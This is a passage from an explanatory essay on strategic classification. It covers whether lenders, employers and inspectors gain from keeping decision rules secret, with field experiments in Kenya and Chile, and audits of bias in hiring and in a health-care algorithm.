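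The most recent rule has a weight of 1 in this average, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when people forget more slowly. Over a long history, the weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many past rules people remember. This sum is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

The other quantity, *k*<sub>in</sub>, is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same set of features. In the loan example, anyone with a true score from 600 to 650 can show a score of 650, so *k*<sub>in</sub> is 51.

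Shao and colleagues show that secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1−γ) or by *k*<sub>in</sub>. The first factor comes from people's memory. Even after the decider adopts the perfect rule, people keep responding to the old ones, and the decider keeps making mistakes until the memory fades. Their algorithm for a secret rule therefore waits for several mistakes before each update, about a dozen when γ is 0.9. By then the average of the rules people remember is close to the current rule, and the decider can learn from their behavior.

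The second factor comes from what the decider can learn from a refusal. People who have no chance of approval under a published rule don't change their features, so the decider sees their true ones. Under a secret rule, they may change their features and still be refused. If the lender refuses someone who shows a score of 640 and later learns that she would have repaid, it can't tell what her original score was, so it learns less from the mistake.

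These results assume that the decider's learning method uses no randomness and that some available rule would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it. They also allow an adversary to choose who applies and in what order. Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some situations, but not that a decider must ever face both in full. A γ of 0.9 doesn't imply that a lender will make ten times as many mistakes in an ordinary year. The model also leaves out the best case for secrecy, because it assumes that people always know and respond to the past rules.

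### Telling people part of the rule

Deciders can also disclose part of a rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the decider can announce anything true, such as a range that contains the cutoff. People start with beliefs about how likely each cutoff is and discard the cutoffs that the announcement rules out. They then weigh their chance of a yes against the effort of faking.

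Suppose the lender's cutoff is 610. If it publishes the number, everyone with a true score of at least 560 gets a loan. Suppose instead that it says only that the cutoff is between 610 and 650, and applicants think every number in that range is equally likely. Within the range, each faked point raises the chance of a loan by about 1/40 and costs just under 1/50 of what the loan is worth. Applicants therefore do best by faking all the way to 650 or not at all, and reaching 650 is worth the cost only for people with true scores of 600 or more. The lender again makes no mistakes, but good applicants spend as much on faking as they would under a published cutoff of 650, and most of them didn't need to fake that many points.

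If the lender instead announces a wider range, 590 to 650, a faked point adds only about 1/60 to the chance of a loan, too little to make faking worthwhile. Nobody fakes, so the lender can use a cutoff of 600, make no mistakes and impose no burden on anyone. This lasts only as long as applicants have no reason to think one cutoff in the range is more likely than another. If they hear from friends that people with 600 keep getting loans, faking up to 600 becomes worthwhile again.

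Sometimes a true announcement helps the decider because it leaves people believing something false. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 2, people who score at least 1.9 deserve to pass, and the decider uses a cutoff of 2. Publishing the cutoff gives an accuracy of 55 percent. If people are 90 percent sure that the cutoff is 1.8, and the decider says only that it is either 1.8 or 2, accuracy rises to 100 percent. Unqualified people aim for 1.8 and fail, while qualified people are close enough to 2 to aim for it and pass. Saying nothing would have worked just as well, because people already considered those the only two possible cutoffs.

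Cohen and colleagues also prove a general result for rules based on a single score, provided the cutoff is no lower than the score people need to be qualified. Complete secrecy never leads to more undeserved approvals than full disclosure, but full disclosure keeps undeserved refusals as low as any announcement can. The loan table is consistent with this, since hiding the cutoff of 600 reduces bad loans and hiding the cutoff of 650 causes good applicants to be refused.

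A lender loses money on a bad loan but may barely notice a good customer it turned away, so lenders and applicants may want different things even when both understand the model perfectly. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that a strong imbalance between these two kinds of error, or large differences in error between social groups, should create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the decider could try to rebut. Regulators could demand error rates first, since nobody could use them to game the rule.

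Hikri and Rosenfeld study more cautious people, who change their features only if this guarantees a yes under every rule the decider says it might use. In their example, a firm announces that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Strong candidates are ready for both, but a candidate who is good at only one has to prepare for the other too, and may decide it isn't worth it.

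In one of their simulations, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9 percent of the time, and a published robust rule was right 88.4 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 94.5 percent when the decider could name two possible rules and 99.2 percent when it could name three, though they had designed the data to show this effect. On census data about employment in Alabama, again with simulated responses, accuracy rose as the decider was allowed to be vaguer, then levelled off, and the most accurate policies were far from completely secret.

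The decider also had to plan for the vagueness. When Hikri and Rosenfeld trained a rule for full disclosure and made it vague afterwards, accuracy quickly fell to 50 percent, which is chance level for their data. Hiding the cutoff of 650 is the same mistake. Vagueness can never lower the social burden of a fixed rule, because people have more possibilities to prepare for. But in one simulation where the decider chose the rule and the vagueness together, the burden fell at first and then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that regulators limit how vague a decider may be and leave it some freedom within that limit.

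### When some people are better at gaming

So far, every applicant could fake the same number of points. Suppose instead that half of the applicants at each score can fake 50 points and the other half can't fake any. With a published cutoff of 600, the lender makes 250 bad loans. With a cutoff of 650, it refuses 250 good applicants who can't fake. At 625, it makes 125 mistakes of each kind. Every published cutoff from 600 to 650 leads to 250 mistakes in total, whereas a secret cutoff of 600 leads to none if nobody fakes. Unequal ability to fake is a much better argument for secrecy than gaming in general, because the lender can't solve the problem by raising the cutoff.

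In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), each person has a natural action, which is what she would do if she weren't trying to impress anyone, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily she can exceed it. As the stakes rise or the measure becomes easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. A credit score of 650 may then be better evidence of an applicant's skill at raising her score than of whether she'll repay. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who already relied on them.

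A decider can respond by relying less on the data, without hiding anything. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that deciders can allocate more accurately if they commit to underusing data that people can manipulate. Our lender could replace its cutoff with a loan size that rises slowly with the score, so that an extra point isn't worth faking. The commitment matters because once the scores are honest, the lender is tempted to use them fully. Publishing the rule could help make the commitment credible, which is a reason to disclose it.

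Ederer, Holden and Meyer make a different case for secrecy in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, but his employer doesn't. If he knows how much each task counts towards his pay, he can concentrate on the easier one. If the employer leaves the weights uncertain, he divides his effort more evenly. The employer wants the effort itself, whereas a lender gains nothing from faked points.

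### When effort is useful to the decider

A decider may gain from disclosing its rule, even when disclosure ruins one of its predictors, if people can respond by becoming more productive. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that wants to hire talented applicants but can't observe talent directly. The firm uses two features. One is causal, such as education, which makes people better at the job and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other is only correlated with talent, such as wearing glasses, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort.

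If the firm keeps its algorithm secret, applicants know that education counts but not which of many possible correlated features the firm uses. If the firm publishes the algorithm, everyone fakes the correlated feature and it becomes useless. Talented applicants can no longer rely on it to stand out, so they have more reason to get an education.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job that pays 10, and half of them are talented. A talented employee is worth 15 to the firm and an untalented one is worth nothing. A degree adds 4 to the worth of either, and it costs talented applicants 6 and the others 12. Eighty percent of the talented applicants wear glasses, compared with 20 percent of the others.

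If the firm keeps its rule secret, there can be a stable outcome in which nobody gets a degree. The firm hires the 50 people who wear glasses, of whom 40 are talented, and makes a profit of 100. A talented applicant already has an 80 percent chance of a job, so a degree would add at most 2 to her expected pay, and it costs 6. If the firm publishes its rule, everyone wears glasses and the firm looks only at degrees. The 50 talented applicants each get a degree, the others find it too expensive, and the firm's profit rises to 450.

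The applicants are worse off. The talented ones' average gain falls from 8 to 4, because they pay for a degree, and the others' falls from 2 to 0. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers disclosure, applicants prefer secrecy, and vice versa.

The firm can also gain when a degree costs both groups about the same, provided degrees raise productivity enough. Everyone may then get one, so the firm can no longer tell who is talented. Applicants can gain too if the degree isn't too expensive. In the example with 50 graduates, by contrast, the firm would have gained from disclosure even if degrees didn't raise productivity, because only talented people found them worth buying.

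Another of their results runs against the usual argument for secrecy. A firm may gain more from disclosure when its correlated feature predicts talent very well, even though disclosure means giving up a better predictor. This is because a very good predictor gives talented people little reason to get an education. The result depends on applicants having something useful to do instead of faking. If the lender's applicants can only fake points and can't become more likely to repay, the lender can't expect this gain.

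These models treat a rule as a formula that people know or estimate, but real people read a description of it. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites evidence that people respond differently to different descriptions of the same rule. In its own simulation of a ride-hailing service, language models played the drivers and could read the platform's rules as text. The effect of disclosure depended on how the platform assigned rides.

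## Randomised experiments on disclosed and predictable rules

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran an experiment to measure how much accuracy a decision rule loses when real people game it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* describes the experiment, which involved 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and randomised who got to see the rule. The researchers built an app modelled on those of digital lenders, which use people's phone behaviour to decide whom to lend to. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time.

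Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people based on its guesses about them. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, "if the app guesses that you are a high income earner". People could raise their payment by using their phones as a high earner would, without earning more at work.

### Deriving a rule that allows for gaming

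The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Each rule turned a few of these into a payment of

α + β′*u*.

Here *u* is the list of features the app observes, β lists the amount it pays per unit of each feature, and α is a fixed sum. To calculate β′*u*, the app multiplies each feature by its amount and adds up the results.

Each person also has a natural behaviour *x*, which is how she would use her phone if nobody paid her to change. Moving away from it costs her effort, and the cost rises with the square of the change, so each extra call is more of a nuisance than the one before. If *C* is the table of numbers that sets how hard each feature is to change, she chooses the *u* that maximises

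α + β′*u* − ½(*u* − *x*)′*C*(*u* − *x*).

At the best *u*, changing a feature slightly more would add as much to her effort as to her payment. This means that β = *C*(*u* − *x*), and therefore

*u* = *x* + *C*⁻¹β.

With a single feature, she changes her behaviour by the reward per unit divided by her cost number. If the app pays 6 cents per call and her cost number is 2, she makes three extra calls.

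An ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the average of (*y* − α − β′*x*)², where *y* is the payment the person ought to get. It assumes that she will go on behaving naturally. A strategy-robust rule uses the behaviour she will show once the rule is in force, so it minimises the expected value of

(*y* − α − β′(*x* + *C*⁻¹β))².

As in Gamba and Hennessy's model, the decider can cancel a shift that is the same for everyone, here by lowering α, so the damage comes from differences between people. Suppose that *y* equals a single feature *x* plus some unpredictable noise, and that *x* has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the ease of gaming, which is 1 divided by the cost number, has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to *x* and the noise. Once α has cancelled the average shift, the avoidable part of the expected squared error is

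(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving *x* too little weight, and the second is the error from uneven gaming. Ordinary regression sets β to 1, which gives an avoidable error of 1, the same as ignoring the feature. The best β is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik also proposed underusing data that people can manipulate, and this approach adds a method for calculating how much to underuse it.

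To estimate *C*, Björkegren and colleagues spent the first months of the study paying people random amounts for single behaviours, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

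Accounting for these costs changed the rules. The standard rule for predicting income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust rule paid slightly less for calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

A lender may not want to run an experiment this large before writing a rule. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements. Even so, in simulations, robust rules built from the guesses did much better than the standard rule for income and about as well for intelligence. A decider may therefore get much of the benefit from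 a rough idea of which features are easy to fake.

### What disclosure cost in Kenya

In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a trait to imitate and a standard or robust rule, which was either secret or disclosed. With a secret rule, participants learned only the trait and the maximum reward. With a disclosed rule, they also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. Nobody who had seen a disclosed rule for a trait later got a secret one for that trait.

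The table shows the typical gap, in dollars, between what people were paid and what their real traits entitled them to (the root mean squared error). It combines results for all the traits, including income, marital status and intelligence test scores.

| Participants | Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| All | Robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |
| Never previously paid for the behaviours in the rule | Standard | 5.12 | 4.68 |
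| Never previously paid for the behaviours in the rule | Robust | 4.41 | 4.11 |

Across all participants, disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23 percent, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. This extra error from publishing a rule is called the cost of transparency. It is the reverse of the price of opacity, which is the extra error from hiding a rule. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one would have raised the error by 9.3 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. That comparison applies to a lender that now relies on secrecy and is considering disclosure. If the lender already had a secret robust rule, publishing it would have raised the error by about 11 percent.

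Secrecy therefore helped both kinds of rule in Kenya, whereas in the loan simulation by Ghalme and colleagues it made a robust rule less accurate. That rule raised the cutoff to 650 and relied on good applicants knowing how far to fake. The robust Kenyan rules had no cutoff and put less weight on features that people could fake, so they didn't rely on anyone faking.

People who couldn't see the rule were also bad at guessing it. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how each rule changed the behaviours it rewarded or penalised. With secret rules, 61 percent of the estimates went in the wrong direction, compared with about 25 percent with disclosed rules. For instance, the standard income rule rewarded calls and penalised sending texts. People who saw it made about 14 more calls than usual and sent about 17 fewer texts, while those who didn't see it made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12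 more texts. None of these four estimates is precise enough to rule out chance.

The advantage of the robust rule under disclosure is better established. Its error was 51 cents lower than the standard rule's across all traits, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.495), because the disclosed groups were small, with 90 weekly observations for the standard rule and 74 for the robust one.

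The 23 percent figure is less certain than it looks. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the comparison for participants they had not previously paid for any of the behaviours in the rule (last two rows of the table). In this group, disclosed rules had smaller errors than secret ones, so transparency no longer reduced accuracy. This reversal may be due to chance, because the error for the secret standard rule is very uncertain, with a standard error of 45 cents. But when both rules were disclosed, the robust rule still had clearly smaller errors than the standard one.

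According to the appendix, the researchers favoured traits for which the standard and robust rules differed most. This tends to select rules that are unusually sensitive to gaming, so an average rule would probably lose less from disclosure and gain less from being made robust.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how accurate a disclosed credit score would be. The researchers predicted personal traits, not loan repayment, and limited each rule to three features so that people could read it on a small screen. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, which reduces the typical error by little more than 1 percent compared with paying everyone the same amount. When a rule predicts this weakly, a little gaming can add more error than the data removed, whereas a lender with better data would start with a more accurate rule.

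The rewards for gaming were small too. By the researchers' cost estimates, a typical participant facing the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts and make one more call, which would raise her payment by about 5 cents. Participants also had only a week at a time, and nobody was selling them advice on how to game the rule. A borrower who needed a loan would probably try harder and might get help. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months working out a digital lender's secret approval patterns, then took $30,000 in a day.

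### Fish inspections in Chile

Some fish vendors in Chile could work out when inspectors would come, even though no one told them. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied a ban on selling Pacific hake in September, when the fish reproduces. The vendors move between outdoor markets in groups called circuits, and typically set up at each market twice a week. In 2015, the national fisheries service agreed to send its inspectors where and when the researchers asked. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

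Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly chose 83 of 106 circuits for inspection. In 39 of them, inspectors followed a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers varied the days but kept the number of visits per week the same. They also randomly assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to more than one.

To measure illegal sales, they trained 29 people to pose as ordinary shoppers and ask for hake, even at stalls that weren't displaying any. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during the month. The table shows how much each kind of inspection reduced the share of stalls where they could buy hake, beyond the fall in circuits without inspections.

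| Inspections | Reduction in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| More than one visit a week | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| One visit a week | 16.2 | 9.0 |

The effects of predictable and unpredictable schedules differed significantly (*p* = 0.036), and only the unpredictable schedule had an effect distinguishable from zero. The difference between frequent and infrequent visits could be chance (*p* = 0.280), but it is surprising that more inspections didn't have a clearly larger effect.

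When inspections follow a regular schedule, vendors can learn when it is safe to sell. Suppose a vendor works four days a week and earns $30 from illegal hake on each day she sells it. With a fine of $200, selling is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of an inspection is below 15 percent. If inspectors come on one of her four days at random, the chance is 25 percent each day, and she stops selling. If they do the same amount of work but always come on Monday, she sells on the other three days.

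Random inspections work only if there are enough of them. If inspectors came on one random day every two weeks, the vendor would face a 12.5 percent chance of a visit each day, and she would sell every day. A visit on a fixed day would at least stop her from selling that day. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove more generally that, in the long run, an agency does better to concentrate on one market when it has few inspectors and to be unpredictable when it has enough.

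The vendors largely behaved as this reasoning suggests. They sold more hake at the markets and on the weekdays where they hadn't met an inspector, and were less likely to hide it there. In the second half of the month, they were more likely to close their stalls where they expected a visit. Among vendors who had received the same number of visits, those who had met inspectors at different markets on different days cut their sales by 9 points more than those who had always met them at the same market on the same weekday. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service chose which market in each circuit to visit, partly for practical reasons.

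Frequent inspections may have done worse because vendors learned from each visit what the inspectors overlooked. Some vendors kept hake out of sight. Others put fresh fish on ice and said that they had bought it before the ban. Inspectors tended to accept this excuse, although the ban covered frozen hake too. Both tricks made the hake harder to sell, since customers prefer fresh fish and buy what they can see.

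In the same example, suppose the vendor can learn to hide the fish. Before she learns, either inspection schedule would deter her from selling. Once she has learned, hiding the fish costs her $5 a day in lost business and gets her past 80 percent of inspections. With a 25 percent chance of a visit, her expected fine falls from $50 to $10, and she makes an average of $15 a day from selling. With a 50 percent chance, it falls from $100 to $20, and she still makes $5. If learning takes four visits, she learns in two weeks with two visits a week, but not until the end of the ban with one.

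The shoppers' reports fit this explanation. Sales in the two groups fell by similar amounts at first, but by the end of the month frequently visited vendors were selling more hake than the others. By then, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. The researchers saw neither practice in uninspected markets far from any inspected ones. But they hadn't specified their tests of learning in advance, and they followed the ban for only one month. Their simulations suggest that frequent visits would work better once vendors had learned all they could under either schedule.

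Vendors had learned how to get past inspectors, so inspections looked more successful when only the fish on display were counted. Across all the inspected circuits without an information campaign, inspections reduced sales of fresh, visible hake by 17.8 points. When the researchers included hidden and frozen fish, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. In the same experiment, sending letters and leaflets to consumers reduced sales by about 13 points on either measure, because hiding fish did not help vendors sell it to customers who didn't want it.

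### Showing borrowers their scores

Disclosure can also change behaviour in ways a decider welcomes. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, worked with Sallie Mae, an American student lender that had begun to let borrowers see their FICO scores online. From a pool of more than 400,000 borrowers, they randomly chose some to receive quarterly emails reminding them that the score was available and explaining how to find it.

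The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019) reports that borrowers who received the emails were 0.7 percentage points less likely to have an account more than 30 days overdue, a reduction of 4 percent. Their scores rose by an average of 0.7 points, on a scale from 300 to 850.

These averages are small partly because the emails led few additional people to look at their scores. Everyone had access, and in the first year 32 percent of those who received the emails looked at least once, compared with 24 percent of those who didn't receive them. The researchers estimate that for borrowers who looked only because of the emails, the chance of an overdue account fell by 9 percentage points and the score rose by about 8 points. The experiment measures the effect of a reminder to look, so it doesn't show what would have happened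 if Sallie Mae had withheld scores from the borrowers it didn't email.

The experiment also can't show what would happen if FICO published its formula. A score is the formula's output for one person at one moment, and many different formulas could produce the same score. A borrower who checks her score every three months sees four scores a year, all her own, and several things in her file will usually have changed between checks. By contrast, the tester who searched for a secret cutoff learned so much from ten queries because she could submit any score she liked.

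Borrowers got some hints about the formula. Sallie Mae's presentation on the programme lists reasons that may come with a score, such as owing too much on credit cards or having a recent collection on file. A borrower can learn from these what to work on, but not how many points each change is worth. A survey a year into the experiment found that people who had received the emails knew their scores better and were less likely to overestimate them. But according to NBER, they were no better at saying whether a particular behaviour helps or harms a score.

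The emails therefore seem to have worked by correcting borrowers' view of their own credit, without teaching them how FICO calculates scores. Overdue accounts also differ from the texts and calls in Kenya because lenders care about late payment itself. The results don't show whether some borrowers also did things that raised their scores without making them safer to lend to.

### When people change only what they report

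Many governments decide who is poor enough for aid by asking about possessions, a method called a proxy-means test. If owning a television counts against a household, the family can hide it from census workers or not buy one. Hiding it makes the test less accurate, while going without one also leaves the family worse off, although the government may never notice.

Björkegren and colleagues include census questions in Indonesia among their examples of attempts to game a rule, and cite a nationwide experiment by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018). Yet the title of that work, *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, suggests that people's behaviour changed little. Both can be true if families gave different answers about televisions but bought them as before. Researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what families say, such as sales figures, to tell these responses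 apart, just as the study in Chile needed shoppers who asked for fish that wasn't on display.

### Disclosure compared with predictability

Secrecy was more useful in Kenya than in Chile. The Kenyan participants had to guess a formula with several parts, and their only feedback was a payment at the end of the week. The Chilean vendors had to notice that inspectors always came on the same day, and some did within a month. People who encounter a simple, regular policy every week may soon work it out, even if the decider keeps it secret.

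None of these experiments varied disclosure and predictability together, so they don't show what happens when a decision-maker publishes the odds of a random policy. Based on the arithmetic in the example of the vendor who earns $30 a day, publishing them would help. If the fisheries service announced that it would inspect her on one of her four working days, drawn at random each week, she would know her daily risk was 25 percent and have reason to stop selling at once. If it announced that inspectors would always come on Monday, she could sell safely on the other three days from the first week.

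## What audits have found in algorithms and in people

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies of racial discrimination that he helped carry out, one of human employers and one of an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. He concludes that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to discover and correct. The studies support much of this, but part of the difference came from how much the researchers could see in each.

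### Fictitious résumés

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They answered 1,300 newspaper advertisements between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They randomly gave half of the résumés names common among White Americans and the other half names common among Black Americans, then counted the invitations to interview.

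Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black names about 15. A better résumé also raised the callback rate more for applicants with White names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were treating the names as a sign of social class.

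Mullainathan likens the work to a covert operation. The researchers collected job advertisements every day, faxed résumés and set up telephone numbers with voicemail, and it took months to get a single data point. They learned only about employers on average, because each employer received about four résumés, far too few to show that it discriminated. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size at one employer, they would have had to send it about 1,130 résumés with each kind of name.

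### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs. These patients can join a programme that provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, a risk score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

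The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and what later happened to each patient. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

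The cause was the algorithm's label, the outcome it was trained to predict. Its makers had chosen medical costs as a proxy for medical need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how sick Black patients were.

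Simple audits would have missed this problem. The algorithm didn't use race, so an auditor could not have tested it by submitting the same patient twice with only the race changed. An auditor who compared the scores with later costs would have found almost no bias, since Black patients in the top 5 percent of scores cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they could also compare the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

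They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table shows who and what each model captured in its highest-risk 3 percent.

| Label | Black share of group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
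| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness nearly doubled the share who were Black and identified more of the illness, but captured less of the spending. Whether that is a better policy depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to treat the sick.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They hoped to build this prototype into a later version.

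Doctors had done much less to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues published the flaw and its remedy without giving patients an easy way to game the score. The score depended on a year of diagnoses, procedures, medicines and bills, which a patient can hardly invent. Hospitals could probably game it more easily, because they record the diagnoses.

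Mullainathan describes this second study as technical and rote, requiring "neither stealth nor resourcefulness". But in a talk earlier that year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), he said that researchers very rarely get to study an algorithm from the inside. He is comparing an outside test of more than a thousand employers with an inside study of one algorithm. He and his colleagues could not have found the problem with the label using only the public information available to a job applicant. And if an employer had let researchers add test résumés to its own recruiters' files, they would not have needed the faxes and voicemail.

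Because the algorithm scored every patient the same way, the researchers' findings applied to all of them, and changing the label it was trained to predict could correct every score. Bertrand and Mullainathan had no such remedy for employers, and Mullainathan notes that training people to overcome implicit bias has a modest effect at best.

### What an auditor can ask an algorithm

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan et al., 2019) develops the comparison into a legal argument. It starts with the difficulty of proving why a firm hires fewer women than men. The managers may lie to a court about their reasons, or may not know them, since people often decide automatically and construct an explanation afterwards.

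With an algorithm, someone has to make the important choices explicitly. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the screener, which scores each applicant, and the trainer, which produces the screener from past cases. Before the trainer can run, its builder must decide which outcome to predict, which facts about applicants to include, and which past cases to use. A manager can say she is looking for good workers, but a builder has to choose a measurable outcome, such as a police officer's number of arrests. A force that selects for arrests will get different recruits from one that selects for good relations with the public.

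The next premise is that a firm can store all this and give it to an auditor. The auditor can then check the choices against the firm's other conduct. If the firm says it predicted attendance because it values attendance most, years of performance reviews and promotions may show otherwise.

The auditor can also run experiments. She can give the screener pairs of applications that differ in one fact, or rerun the trainer with another outcome or other data to see what screener it produces. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest training it on invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than White ones. If the resulting screener still favors White applicants, something in the trainer is wrong. These tests don't require the auditor to understand the code, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading code often cannot reveal what a program will do.

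From these premises, they conclude that an auditor can trace a gap between groups to its sources. For example, suppose a data-entry firm trains a screening algorithm to predict how many hours applicants will spend at work, and it accepts 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women. The auditor retrains it to predict the amount of data entered, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4, so the choice of outcome accounted for 6 points. She can test the choice of inputs and training cases in the same way. Any remaining gap may reflect differences between the applicants that arose before they applied.

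The conclusion holds only if firms keep the records and let outsiders examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require both, and warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan adds that a regulator would need money and trained auditors. He points to financial markets, where firms already keep and report extensive records without losing their commercial secrets. If the records go only to a regulator or a court, applicants learn nothing that would help them game the screener.

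Kleinberg and colleagues also limit their argument to cases where the trainer, the screener and the data are "fixed, stored objects". Systems that place online advertisements may retrain continuously, so the version that made a decision may no longer exist by the time anyone complains.

### How much people disagree

Researchers can also question people directly if the employer cooperates. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe a "noise audit," in which several professionals judge the same case separately. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700. For claims adjusters, the median difference was 43 percent.

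*Noise* also recounts a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous in only three cases on whether to send the defendant to prison. In one case, the average prison term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years. The judges knew their sentences would not be carried out, and the study predates the federal guidelines that later narrowed their discretion, so it doesn't measure how much sentences vary today.

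People can also give different answers to the same question at different times. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by an average of 71 percent. So an auditor who gives one person the same case twice, with one fact changed, can't assume that the change caused any difference in the answers.

These audits suggest that people are not completely inscrutable, because the insurer measured its underwriters' inconsistency fairly easily once it tried. But the measurement doesn't explain why one underwriter charged more than another, and the insurer couldn't retrain either of them on different past cases to find out.

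Auditors can also use records of real decisions. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that works for both people and algorithms. It flags decisions in which equally qualified people fare better in one group than in another, even if nobody meant to discriminate and race played no explicit part. With good records, an auditor could apply it to 200 loan officers without sending them any test cases.

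Disagreement between people can help an auditor. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it gives her a loan. If one model refuses everyone with a credit score below 620, nobody learns whether they would have repaid, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether the cutoff is too strict for one group. If the lender instead assigns files to loan officers at random, some applicants with a score of 600 reach lenient officers and get loans. Whether they repay is evidence about similar applicants whom stricter officers refused.

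Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, solved a problem of this kind using New York City bail decisions. The city's records show misconduct only by defendants whom a judge released, but cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. The researchers used this assignment to build algorithms that eliminated the discrimination the researchers measured and also predicted misconduct more accurately. A lender that has already replaced its officers with one model would have to approve a random sample of applicants below the cutoff to produce similar evidence.

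### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

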